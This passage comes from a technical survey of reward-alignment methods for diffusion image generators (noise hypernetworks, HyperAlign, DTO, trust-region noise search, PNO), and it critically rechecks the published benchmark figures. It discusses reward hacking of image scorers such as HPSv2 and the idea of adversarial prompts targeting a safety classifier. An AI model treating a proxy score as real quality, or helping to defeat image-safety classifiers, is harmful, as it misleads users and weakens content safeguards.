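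For a single number, the penalty equals the true KL divergence if the network adds the same constant to every draw. If the network instead halves every draw, the divergence is 0.32 but the penalty is only 0.125. The proof requires that any change in the input changes the correction by at most $L$ times as much, with $L$ below 1, and it limits the error to $d(-\log(1-L)-L)$. At $d=16{,}384$, that limit is 0.8 for $L=0.01$ but 88 for $L=0.1$, whereas the weighted gains in the ReNO experiment above add up to only about 1. Training does not limit $L$. It starts with a correction of zero and relies on the penalty to keep the correction small. The guarantee that images cannot diverge more than the noise does therefore applies to the exact KL divergence, which the penalty may understate.

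*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) closes this gap. Its method, LeNO, adds a little random noise of spread $\sigma$ to each correction and rescales the result to the original length. If the predicted correction is zero, the output is still exactly Gaussian. For a predicted correction $\mu$, the divergence is at most $\mathbb{E}\|\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2$, however fast $\mu$ changes. LeNO learns by comparing the scores of several random corrections to the same noise, so it doesn't need the scorer's gradient. In a toy problem with two conditions, a search for each sample called the generator 960 times and reached average rewards of 0.90 and 0.83. LeNO reached 0.84 and 0.86 with one correction.

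### How much of the gain survives

The hypernetwork is the generator itself with LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that sit alongside its frozen weights. Training used about 70,000 prompts, six H100 graphics cards, and ReNO's four scorers with the same weights. None of the prompts came from GenEval, where the averages and times per image were:

| Generator | Unoptimised | Hypernetwork | ReNO |
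|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, 4 steps | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | 0.76 (40 s) |

The hypernetwork achieved about half of ReNO's gain and ran 44 to 100 times faster. It was trained with one-step generation but also raised SANA-Sprint's score at four steps, from 0.73 to 0.77. At 32 steps the gain was only 0.01. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models (2025)*, which uses reinforcement learning to learn the initial noise, also found the largest gains at low step counts.

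Noise hypernetworks require training, even though the generator's weights stay the same, and they share two drawbacks with fine-tuning. The scorer has to be chosen before training, whereas ReNO can switch scorers from one request to the next, and the learned correction has to work on prompts the hypernetwork has never seen. No scorer runs when a user requests an image, so nothing detects a failed correction.

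The hypernetwork also makes images slightly less varied. Eyring and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with SANA-Sprint and measured their similarity using DINO, an image model. The average similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.83 with the hypernetwork. In a similar test on SD-Turbo, ReNO lowered it from 0.77 to 0.71. The ReNO paper suggests that optimisation adds structure to the noise and makes the arrays more different from one another, which seems to conflict with the aim of keeping them Gaussian.

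One could also train the one-step generator directly on the same scorers. When Eyring and colleagues did this to SANA-Sprint with LoRA adapters, its GenEval score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and its images had obvious artefacts. This baseline had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and they knew of no well-founded way to train a one-step generator towards the ideal distribution. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward (2026)* has since proposed one, which compares the distributions at every noise level. This method gave better trade-offs between reward and image quality than earlier one-step versions of SDXL, so the 2025 result doesn't show that changing the weights is a bad approach in general.

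### HyperAlign: generating weights for each request

Noise hypernetworks do not carry over well to generators with many steps. In *HyperAlign*, Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) tried to train one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but memory use exploded and the pictures were distorted, because the gradient again had to pass back through every sampling step to reach the initial noise.

HyperAlign uses a hypernetwork that outputs LoRA adapter weights. At each step, the hypernetwork takes the current latent, the step number and the prompt as input, and generates adapters for the generator's attention layers. A version that needs less computation generates the adapters once per image. HyperAlign is a borderline case among the methods covered here because the generator's stored weights never change, but the adapters make the network that produces the image different for each request, and in the full version for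 each step.

With HPSv2 as the target, the full version raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 0.250 to 0.296 and took 5 seconds per image, compared with 3 for the plain model. ImageReward, which was held out, rose from 0.11 to 0.77. These results depend on a second training term that keeps the model close to images people preferred. Without it, HPSv2 rose to 0.313, but the CLIP score fell from 0.275 to 0.250 and the pictures looked oversaturated. Xie and colleagues also adapted HyperAlign to one-step SD-Turbo, where it raised ImageReward from 0.56 to 1.33, while a noise hypernetwork reached 0.87. Both methods lowered the CLIP score.

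Training took 8 GPU-hours, which makes it possible to work out when paying in advance is worthwhile. If a search takes $t_s$ seconds per image and the trained method $t_f$, training pays for itself after

$$N=\frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_s-t_f}$$

images. DyMO, the inference-time method that MIRA failed to beat, took 162 seconds per image in the same tests and reached almost the same HPSv2 score, 0.294. That gives $28{,}800/157\approx183$ images, and the count starts again with every new scorer.

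## Direct Trajectory Optimization: avoiding gradients through the network

ReNO is fast because its generators need only one step. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Direct Trajectory Optimization (DTO), which reduces the computation for ordinary generators with 28 or 50 steps. DTO runs the network forwards as usual but never differentiates it. It treats the network's noise predictions as numbers that the optimiser can change, and gradients pass only through the short formula that takes the sampler from one step to the next.

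### Gradients through the sampling formula

With DDIM at $\eta=0$, the image depends only on the initial noise and on the predictions along the way. DTO stores all of these in one list, the trajectory:

$$\tau=(x_T,e_T,\dots,e_1)$$

Here $e_t$ is the stored prediction for step $t$, which starts out as the network's ordinary guided prediction. Each DDIM step is a weighted sum of $x_t$ and $e_t$, so all the steps together make one long sum:

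$$x_0=\frac{x_T}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-\rho_{t-1})\,e_t,\qquad \rho_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}$$

In the earlier example, with $\alpha_t=0.25$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$, the bracket is 0.40. Raising one number in $e_t$ by 1 therefore lowers the matching number in the final latent by 0.40, so the gradient for $e_t$ is −0.40 times the gradient for $x_0$. The program has to differentiate only the scorer and the image decoder, then multiply the result by the constant for each step.

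In a real sampler, changing an early prediction alters the network's input at every later step, but DTO's gradient ignores this effect. An earlier method, FlowChef, took a similar shortcut. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) explains that FlowChef's derivation starts from the full chain rule and then drops the factor that involves the network. FlowChef's inventors call this gradient skipping. Zhang and colleagues argue that their DTO gradient is exact, rather than approximate, for the problem in which the predictions are free variables.

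DTO solves a different problem from DNO and ReNO. Those methods change an input, and the image is still what the frozen model produces from that input. DTO also keeps the weights frozen, but it edits the network's predictions. The edited predictions are no longer the network's outputs, and there may be no noise or prompt embedding from which the model would have made the same image.

The long sum also shows why free predictions are dangerous. Every part of the gradient is a multiple of the gradient for $x_0$, so a step of plain gradient ascent on the whole trajectory moves the final latent in the same direction as a step on that latent alone, but much further. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, where $\alpha_T$ is about 0.005, the step is around 200 times as long. This calculation does not depend on what the network has learned about images.

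### Pulling the predictions back

DTO brings the network back in after every gradient step. A run goes as follows.

1. Run the sampler normally and store the initial noise and all the predictions.
2. Score the image, compute the gradient as above and move every number in the trajectory a little.
3. Run the sampler again from the changed initial noise. At each step, the network makes a fresh guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon_t$ from the current $x_t$, and the program blends it with the stored one.
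4. Score the new image and keep it if it is the best so far. Return to step 2, ten times in all.

The blend in step 3 is

$$e_t\leftarrow\tilde\epsilon_t+w_t\,(e_t-\tilde\epsilon_t),\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}1-t/T, & t\ge T/2\\ 1, & t<T/2\end{cases}$$

With 50 steps, $w_t$ is 0 at the first step, so the network's prediction replaces the stored one. At $t=40$ the weight is 0.2, so a network prediction of 0.8 and a stored value of 1.0 blend to 0.84. The weight reaches 0.5 at $t=25$ and then jumps to 1 for the last 24 steps.

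With a weight of 1, the fresh prediction has no effect. In those last 24 steps, the sampler uses the predictions from the first run plus whatever the optimiser has added since, even though the latent at step 24 has changed. The published algorithm still calls the network in these steps and multiplies its output by zero.

The schedule builds on earlier work on when classifier-free guidance matters. In *How Much To Guide*, Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2025) found that guidance in only the first 30% to 50% of the steps gave images of about the same quality as guidance throughout. They explain that little noise remains in the later steps, so the sampler has few directions left to take. DTO therefore gives the network most control early on. With HPSv2 as the target, the published schedule reached 40.8, higher than the 34.1 from a weight that rose evenly to the end and the 31.4 from a constant weight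 of 0.5.

Most of the gain comes from the initial noise. When Zhang and colleagues let the optimiser change only $x_T$, HPSv2 still rose to 37.5, or 81% of the full gain. When it could change only the second half of the trajectory, the score rose only from 23.5 to 24.3. They conclude that early steps matter more. A simpler explanation may be that the formula multiplies the gradient by about 14 for $x_T$ but by only about 0.06 for a typical late prediction, while all the variables share one learning rate. The pull-back does not act on $x_T$, and DTO lacks DNO's penalty on improbable noise.

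### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the score after one round. They assume that the score never changes by more than $L$ times the distance that the trajectory moves. With $\ell$ for the step size and $\hat\tau$ for the trajectory after the pull-back, and leaving out the sampler from the notation,

$$R(\hat\tau)\;\ge\;R(\tau)+\ell\,\|\nabla R\|^2-L\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-w_t)\,\|\tilde\epsilon_t-e_t\|+O(\ell^2)$$

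The second term is the gain from the gradient step, and the third is the most the pull-back can undo. Zhang and colleagues note that the bound is uninformative when the stored predictions have drifted far from the network's or when the gradient is already small.

The first case almost certainly covers the paper's experiments. Let $D$ be the sum. The gradient's norm is at most $L$, so the bound guarantees an increase only if $\ell\|\nabla R\|^2$ exceeds $D^2/\ell$. With the paper's step size of 0.01, a $D$ of 1 would require a gain of more than 100 points in a single step, whereas HPSv2 rose by 17 points over a whole run. Each prediction has a norm of around 128, and the measured drift averaged 12% of that. Even if most of the drift fell in the late steps, which do not count towards $D$, the early steps would need to have almost none for the bound to guarantee an increase. The support for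 the pull-back therefore comes from the experiments.

### The common test

Zhang and colleagues ran DTO and several earlier methods on the 400 test prompts that Wu and colleagues assembled for HPSv2, 300 of them from users of image generators and 100 from photo captions. Every method started from the same noise for a given prompt and produced one image. HPSv2 was the target. VQAScore, one of the held-out scorers, asks a model that can read images whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and records the probability of "yes". The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with times on an NVIDIA H100 graphics card, were:

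| Method | Seconds | HPSv2 (target) | CLIP score | VQAScore | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1.3 | 23.48 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 | 20.72 |
| Best of 10 | 6.3 | 27.48 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.565 | 21.35 |
| Best of 20 | – | 28.14 | 30.23 | 78.01 | 0.643 | 21.45 |
| DATE | 16.6 | 29.19 | 28.47 | 72.54 | 0.339 | 21.38 |
| ReNeg | – | 29.07 | 26.64 | 66.68 | 0.173 | 21.11 |
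| DNO | 427 | 33.70 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.591 | 22.29 |
| DTO | 16.7 | 40.75 | 30.51 | 79.20 | 0.702 | 23.41 |
| DTO without pull-back | – | 44.49 | 26.98 | 71.42 | −0.038 | 23.42 |

DTO was about 26 times faster than DNO, although the paper's text gives the figure as 10. Eleven ordinary runs of the sampler account for 14.7 seconds of DTO's time, which leaves 2 seconds for scoring and gradients. DTO also used less memory, 11 GB compared with DNO's 18 GB.

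The table shows weak results for the older methods. DNO beat best-of-10 by 6 points on the target, but the two tied on the CLIP score, and best-of-10 scored slightly higher on VQAScore while taking about a seventieth of the time. The two embedding methods, ReNeg and DATE, fell below the plain model on the CLIP score, and ReNeg also fell below it on VQAScore. ReNeg ran without its per-prompt refinement because the code for it was not public.

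DTO came first among the complete methods on every score, but its lead varied widely. Best-of-20 is the fairest comparison, since it takes about as long. DTO's gain over the plain model was 3.7 times that of Best-of-20 on HPSv2, but only 1.16 times on VQAScore and 1.09 times on ImageReward.

On GenAIBench, a set of 1,600 prompts, DTO's lead over best-of-10 on held-out scorers nearly disappeared. DTO raised HPSv2 from 24.7 to 39.2, while best-of-10 reached only 28.2. But DTO scored 0.617 on ImageReward and 67.6 on VQAScore, compared with 0.610 and 66.9 for best-of-10. With SDXL, best-of-10 was slightly ahead on both CLIP score and VQAScore. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO did clearly worse than best-of-10 on ImageReward, CLIP score and VQAScore.

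Two annotators also rated images for 50 of the HPSv2 prompts, giving each a single score from 1 to 5 for both appearance and match to the prompt. DTO averaged 3.60, the plain model 3.00, and the other four methods between 3.31 and 3.36. In a second, blind round with Stable Diffusion 3, the averages were 4.26 for DTO, 4.14 for best-of-10 and 4.04 for no optimisation. The annotators agreed well, but with so few images, the 0.12 difference between DTO and best-of-10 could easily be due to chance.

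DTO can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. For a prompt requesting Keqing, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, the optimised image showed someone else.

### When the main result is the optimised score

Zhang and colleagues use HPSv2 both as the target and as their main measure of success, and they describe the 17-point rise as better alignment. Results in the same table cast doubt on this. Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DTO scores far higher on HPSv2 than its successor, plain Stable Diffusion 3, which scores 29.7. It also scores higher on PickScore and the CLIP score, which, like HPSv2, compare CLIP encodings of the image and the text. But plain Stable Diffusion 3 scores higher on the two metrics that work differently, with 1.105 against 0.702 on ImageReward and 83.9 against 79.2 on VQAScore. The annotators also rated plain Stable Diffusion 3 higher, at 4.04 against 3.60, though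 on different images.

HPSv2 can fail badly as a measure of image quality. The run without the pull-back had the highest HPSv2 score in the table, 44.5, but its example picture was visibly noisy. Its FID against real photographs rose from 135 to 236, while the run with the pull-back had an FID of 131. Its ImageReward score fell below the plain model's. PickScore was the same with and without the pull-back, so using it as the only held-out scorer would not have revealed the problem.

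Other researchers have found the same weakness in HPSv2. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images in which one had an obvious defect, such as a duplicated limb. HPSv2 scored the image without the defect higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, while ImageReward did so in 133. When they fine-tuned a model on HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and the images matched the prompt less well. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a fine-tuning run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated at around step 160. Both fine-tuning experiments changed the model's weights, but DTO optimises the same scorer and has direct access to its gradient.

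DTO's images did not collapse in this way, according to ImageReward, VQAScore and the annotators. The method seems to improve images about as much as choosing the best of 20, or somewhat more. Most of the additional rise in HPSv2 does not seem to reflect an improvement that the other metrics or the annotators can detect.

The choice of target also affects which metrics improve. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the CLIP score instead, VQAScore rose to 83.1, the highest value they obtained with Stable Diffusion 1.5. But ImageReward reached only 0.24, below the 0.35 that best-of-10 achieved with the same target.

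### Searching without any gradients

DTO needs a differentiable scorer. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) presents TRS, a method without this requirement. TRS searches over the initial noise and needs only a score for each noise array it tries. Because it changes only the noise, every image it returns is an ordinary output of the frozen model.

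TRS adapts an algorithm for tuning expensive systems by trial and error. In the image experiments, it had a budget of 400 images per prompt, in batches of 20:

1. Spend the first 20% of the budget on random noise arrays and keep the best 15 as centres. Around each centre lies a box, the trust region, with sides of 0.8.
2. Make new candidates by adding random changes to the centres, on a scale set by the size of the box. A random mask leaves some of the numbers in each candidate untouched, anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of them.
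3. Generate and score the whole batch.
4. Enlarge a box by half after three improvements in a row, and shrink it by the same factor after three failures in a row.
5. Move the boxes to the 15 best arrays found so far anywhere, and return to step 2.

The last step gradually shifts the search from exploring many starting points to refining a few. The original algorithm kept its regions separate, but Schweiger and colleagues found this worked less well for noise. They also limit how many numbers can change when a box is large, because images showed visible noise once the sides exceeded about 1.6.

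They tested TRS on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, with ImageReward and HPSv2 as targets in separate runs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2 on its original scale (0.322 corresponds to 32.2 above), the results included:

| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | −0.16 | 0.246 | 2.5 |
| OC-Flow (uses gradients) | 0.42 | 0.277 | 335 |
| Best of 400 | 1.44 | 0.302 | 208 |
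| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 0.319 | 227 |
| TRS, boxes of fixed size | 1.60 | 0.318 | 227 |
| TRS | 1.62 | 0.322 | 227 |

TRS did best, but random sampling with the same budget achieved 90% of its ImageReward gain and 74% of its HPSv2 gain. Changing the size of the boxes, the feature the method is named after, added only 0.02 to ImageReward. In the paper's own results, CMA-ES is slightly ahead of TRS on SDXL-Lightning, an eight-step version of SDXL, although the paper says TRS beats all the other methods on both generators. CMA-ES is a standard evolutionary optimiser from 2001, used here in a simplified form that can handle thousands of variables.

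These scores are much lower than DTO's HPSv2 of 40.8, and TRS took far longer to reach them, though the prompts and graphics cards differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Schweiger and colleagues put typical high-quality images between 0.25 and 0.35 on HPSv2. TRS stays within that range while DTO goes well above it, as one would expect if some of DTO's score comes from images the model would not make by itself. TRS can still exploit a scorer. Schweiger and colleagues show images that gained high ratings but missed the point of the prompt, and they report no held-out scores for images.

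Their experiment on generating small molecules with three given chemical properties does include an independent check, the share of molecules that are chemically stable. The average distance from the targets fell from 1.21 to 0.39 with TRS and to 0.83 with the gradient method OC-Flow. Stability fell from 88% to 86% with TRS and to 68% with OC-Flow. For proteins of 50 residues, TRS raised the average score for designability (whether some amino-acid sequence would be likely to fold into the generated shape) from 0.05 to 0.65, while random sampling reached 0.53. The designable proteins from TRS were much more alike than those from the plain model, and Schweiger and colleagues note that TRS suits users who want one excellent result better than those who want a varied set.

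A random search can also beat a guided one. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) introduced ZeNO for one-step generators. From a single noise array, ZeNO tries 16 small random changes, moves towards those that scored above average and repeats this 200 times. The reward came from an object detector that checked whether the image matched the prompt. With SDXL-Turbo and prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, ZeNO succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 93% for best-of-N using the same number of images. When the prompts specified where the objects should be, ZeNO succeeded only 68% of the time and best-of-N 90%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ZeNO's heavy dependence on its starting noise, which they say is especially harmful for positions because a small shift in an object's position can change the reward a lot.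 TRS should be less dependent on its starting noise, since it begins with 80 independent draws.

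## Prompt-Noise Optimization: changing both to prevent unsafe images

The methods so far search for a better picture of what the user asked for. Safety is harder, because the prompt may describe something that should not appear, and then no noise will give a picture that is both safe and faithful to the prompt. In December 2024, Peng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on DNO, proposed Prompt-Noise Optimization (PNO), which changes the prompt embedding and the noise trajectory together until Q16 rates the image as safe. On prompts that usually produce unsafe images, Q16 flags about 1% of PNO's results. But PNO optimises images to pass Q16, so that figure is weak evidence of safety, and the paper's other measurements matter more.

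### The loss and the stopping rule

Write $f(x_0)$ for Q16's probability that the finished image is safe. PNO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=5-5f(x_0)$$

so the loss is 0 for an image that Q16 rates as certainly safe and 5 for one that it rates as certainly unsafe. Peng and colleagues add the penalty on improbable noise from Tang and colleagues.

The program first tries five noise trajectories and keeps the one whose image has the lowest loss. If that image does not pass, the program works back through all the sampling steps, slightly adjusts the embedding and the noise, and generates a new image. It repeats this until the loss falls below 2.5, for at most 25 iterations. If the first image passes, the user gets it unchanged.

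A loss of 2.5 corresponds to $f=0.5$, where Q16 rates an image as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The search can therefore end with an image that Q16 rates 51% likely to be safe. An operator could require 90% by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but this would presumably take more iterations and change the picture more.

The embedding affects the image differently from the noise. Each $z_t$ enters the sampler once, while the embedding $c$ enters the network at every step, so its gradient is a sum over the whole run:

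$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial c}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial c}$$

The last factor is the effect of $c$ on step $t$ alone, with $x_t$ held fixed. The program already computes the preceding factor for the noise, so optimising the embedding too adds almost no time or memory to a run.

### The argument for changing both

Peng and colleagues argue that changing only the prompt embedding or only the noise has a drawback. The embedding mostly determines what the picture shows, and the noise determines how the model draws it. If the embedding describes something explicit, different noise only rearranges the details. Changing only the embedding does make the image safe, but the embedding then has to change so much that the picture departs from the prompt more than necessary.

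Let $g_c$ and $g_z$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the embedding and the noise. For small changes,

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g_c\cdot\Delta c+g_z\cdot\Delta z$$

Suppose the loss has to fall by $A$ and the noise supplies $B$ of that. The embedding must then move by at least

$$\|\Delta c\|\ge\frac{A-B}{\|g_c\|}$$

If the loss must fall by 2 and $g_c$ has a norm of 4, the embedding has to move by 0.5 when it is the only thing changed. If changing the noise lowers the loss by 0.5, the embedding only has to move by 0.375.

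This is only the smallest movement that would suffice, and nothing in PNO's loss asks for a small movement. On the first step of plain gradient descent, the embedding moves exactly as far as it would if the noise were fixed. Any saving comes from stopping sooner, because the changes to the noise help the loss to reach 2.5. If both gradients stay constant, the embedding moves by a total of

$$\frac{A\,\|g_c\|}{\|g_c\|^2+\|g_z\|^2}$$

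This equals 0.375 in the example if $g_z$ has a norm of about 2.3. With a norm of 1, it would be 0.47, a saving of only 6%. Peng and colleagues say that $g_z$ is typically small when the prompt is explicit, so the saving should be smallest for the prompts that need the most correction.

A short move in embedding space can also change the picture a lot, and the argument leaves out any loss of fidelity from changing the noise. In the DNO example, changing the noise alone turned a black duck white. Since the loss does not include prompt fidelity, a larger search space gives the optimiser more ways to reach a safe image, whether that image follows the prompt or ignores it. The paper's map of embeddings shows the jointly optimised ones closest to the original, but the map was made with t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions without preserving distances.

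### How much each part contributes

The experiments use prompts from the I2P benchmark. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) built I2P by searching Lexica, an online gallery of AI-generated images, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The search yielded 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. Most look harmless as text. A toxic-language detector flagged only 1.5% of them, so blocking bad words would not help much.

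Peng and colleagues kept the 331 hardest prompts, those for which the dataset predicts unsafe images more than 90% of the time. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 they obtained these results:

| What PNO may change | Flagged by Q16 | CLIP score | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding only | 3% | 20.78 | 13.07 |
| Noise only | 20% | 26.66 | 27.71 |
| Both | 1% | 23.89 | 6.55 |
| Both, without the choice of starting noise | 2% | 19.52 | 9.65 |

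Changing both inputs gave a CLIP score 3.1 points higher than changing the embedding alone, with slightly fewer flagged images and half as many iterations. This supports the idea that changing the noise leaves less for the embedding to correct. However, noise-only optimisation stayed much closer to the prompt than joint optimisation did, so the joint version isn't better in every respect.

The choice of starting noise made an even larger difference, at 4.4 CLIP points, probably because some starting noise already produces an image that passes, which makes optimisation unnecessary. Q16 flagged 73% of single images from the plain model, and for 43% of the prompts it flagged all ten images. The share of prompts with a passing image among the first five must therefore lie between 27% and 57%. If those images keep the plain model's CLIP score of about 27, the images that PNO does alter must average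 somewhere between 19 and 23, a larger loss of fidelity than the overall average of 23.89 indicates.

Noise-only optimisation is no better here than drawing more images. Generating 40 images per prompt and keeping the safest left 23% flagged, with a CLIP score of 26.65, almost the same as the noise-only row. Both results still contradict the claim that noise merely rearranges the details, because changing only the noise was enough to produce an image that Q16 did not flag for more than three-quarters of these prompts.

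The average in the noise-only row is also above 25, which is impossible if the cap of 25 iterations applied. Peng and colleagues may have used a higher cap for that run, or counted the five starting draws as iterations. Either way, the iteration counts don't precisely measure how much faster the joint version is.

The step size controls the trade-off between safety and fidelity. At 0.07, the setting in the table above, PNO made large changes and left 1% of images flagged. At 0.01, the CLIP score rose to 25.82, but 12% remained flagged. The runs at 0.01 averaged 20.64 iterations, so many probably hit the cap before reaching the threshold. A step size of 0.03 gave more flagged images and a lower CLIP score than 0.07, so the relationship isn't entirely smooth.

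### Against other safety methods

For the main comparison, Peng and colleagues gave every rival method ten attempts per prompt and kept the safest image. They also had four vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, look for any of 20 unsafe elements, and counted an image as unsafe if at least two of the four models did. These models were not part of the optimisation. The results included:

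| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Flagged by vision-language models | CLIP score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43% | 31% | 27.26 | 19.43 |
| UCE | 80% | 25% | 20.63 | 18.15 |
| Prompt rewriting | 5% | 9% | 18.28 | 18.50 |
| Negative prompt | 17% | 9% | 25.58 | 19.32 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 9% | 7% | 23.46 | 19.06 |
| PNO, step size 0.01 | 12% | 8% | 25.82 | 19.34 |
| PNO, step size 0.02 | 6% | 7% | 24.46 | 19.05 |
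| PNO, step size 0.07 | 1% | 5% | 23.89 | 18.82 |

(UCE is a method that computes edited weights from a list of concepts. For prompt rewriting, GPT-4o turned each prompt into a safer one.)

Measured with Q16, PNO had a failure rate of 1%, compared with 9% for Safe Latent Diffusion. Measured with the vision-language models, the rates were 5% and 7%, or about 17 and 23 of the 331 images, and a gap of six images could easily be due to chance. At a step size of 0.02, PNO tied with Safe Latent Diffusion on the vision-language models' measure and had a CLIP score one point higher. At 0.01, its results were very close to those of a plain negative prompt, which needs no optimisation.

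The fidelity advantage over Safe Latent Diffusion is also uncertain. The paper reports CLIP scores for seven categories, and their simple average is 23.2 for PNO and 23.3 for Safe Latent Diffusion. A weighted average could differ, but PNO's lead of 0.4 in the main results is too small to rely on. On HPSv2, PNO scored below Safe Latent Diffusion in all seven categories, with an average of 0.248 against 0.257. PNO's images may therefore be slightly less attractive, though both averages are close to the plain model's 0.255.

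Generating more images per prompt doesn't close the gap on Q16. With 40 images per prompt, Safe Latent Diffusion still left 3% flagged, and its CLIP score fell to 22.75. Selection helps the plain model even less. All ten of its attempts failed for 43% of prompts, but that figure would be only about 4% if every prompt gave an unsafe image 73% of the time. Some prompts must therefore almost always lead to images that Q16 flags, and for those a method has to change the prompt or steer the sampler.

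UCE's result is strange. Q16 rejected all ten images for 80% of the prompts, a higher share than it rejected after a single attempt with the unedited model, but the vision-language models flagged only 25%. Peng and colleagues had asked UCE to erase all 20 concepts at once, and the low CLIP score suggests that this damaged the model. Q16 may have reacted to distorted pictures that contained nothing unsafe. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about how UCE performs when it erases only one or two concepts.

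Two other entries do not fit the rest of the data. Prompt rewriting has 5% of its images flagged in the main results, but between 18% and 52% in each of the seven categories, with a simple average of 38%. No weighting of those categories can produce 5%. PNO comes out ahead with either number, but prompt rewriting, which has poor fidelity, looks strong on safety only if the 5% figure is right.

The sexual category is more puzzling. After ten attempts, Q16 flagged only 12% of the plain model's images in this category. PNO stops once Q16 accepts an image, so it should have left most of them unchanged. Yet the average CLIP score fell from 29.6 to 22.2. If three-quarters of the images had kept their original scores, the rest would have had to average about zero, far below the 13.9 scored by SalUn, a fine-tuned model whose images bore little relation to the prompts. The PNO images may have come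 from runs with a second classifier in the loss. Peng and colleagues report such runs elsewhere in the paper, with a CLIP score of 22.9 for the same category.

### What counts as faithful

The paper's examples help explain the low scores. For "a train covered with graffiti by diane arbus", PNO produced a train without graffiti. For a prompt about a zombie schoolgirl in tattered clothes, it produced a teenager who did not look like a zombie. Peng and colleagues present both as successes because the images are safe and keep other elements of the prompt.

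Many operators would consider the original pictures harmless. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports a false-positive rate of roughly 9% for the classifiers it used, including Q16, which matches the share of images still flagged under the strongest setting of its method. If Q16 has a similar false-positive rate on PNO's test prompts, reducing the flagged share to 1% means altering a fair number of images that were already acceptable. Some of the lost fidelity would then come from changes that satisfy the classifier without improving safety.

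PNO rarely changes the images generated from everyday prompts. Peng and colleagues tested it on captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. Q16 flagged 3% of the plain model's images and none of PNO's, while the CLIP score barely changed, from 27.27 to 27.25. Most images were identical with and without PNO because they passed at the first attempt. Leaving these images unchanged is an advantage over negative prompts and edited weights, which act on every request whether or not anything is wrong.

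### Newer image models

PNO also works with models other than Stable Diffusion 1.5, although less completely:

| Model | Flagged by Q16 | Flagged by vision-language models | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 91% | 86% | 27.21 |
| SDXL with PNO | 15% | 17% | 24.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 53% | 28.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with PNO | 11% | 7% | 23.02 |
| FLUX | 44% | 27% | 24.61 |
| FLUX with PNO | 3% | 6% | 22.57 |

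Evaluations with the vision-language models also show large improvements for all three. But PNO failed on about one prompt in seven with SDXL, even as measured by Q16, and it lowered Stable Diffusion 3's CLIP score by 5.5 points. These failures matter more than those in the main test, because the newer models are closer to what people use.

The baselines here are weaker than in the main comparison, where SDXL had ten attempts and Q16 flagged 45% of the selected images. SDXL's CLIP score was also two points higher there. Choosing the safest of ten images slightly lowered the CLIP score for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it is unlikely to have raised SDXL's by that much. The two tests probably used different prompts or settings, so their numbers cannot be combined. The table shows that PNO transfers to newer models, but without Safe Latent Diffusion or best-of-ten runs on the same prompts, it does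 not show that PNO is the best option for them.

### Adversarial prompts

Peng and colleagues also tested 50 adversarial prompts about violence from the Ring-A-Bell collection. Q16 flagged none of PNO's images, compared with 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion, 40% for a negative prompt and 76% for the plain model. The vision-language models flagged 8% for PNO, 32% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 56% for the plain model.

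This is better evidence for PNO than the main comparison because PNO still leads under judges it did not optimise for, with four unsafe images against 16. UCE was the closest rival on that measure, with 24%. The prompts are unreadable, so PNO's CLIP score of 17.05, well below its score on I2P, is not a useful measure of fidelity here.

PNO has an advantage over safeguards that act in advance because it checks the finished image, however innocent the prompt looks. But the test prompts were written to defeat other safeguards, not PNO. An attacker who knew which classifier checks the image could target that classifier, and Peng and colleagues did not test that case. The sample is also small. If PNO failed on 5% of such prompts, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing no failures in 50.

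The paper goes too far in concluding that all the other approaches do much worse on adversarial prompts than on I2P. Measured by Q16, Safe Latent Diffusion's failure rate rose only from 9% to 12%, and UCE's stayed at 80%. Measured by the vision-language models, UCE's failure rate was also almost unchanged, but Safe Latent Diffusion's rose more than fourfold.

### What Q16 misses

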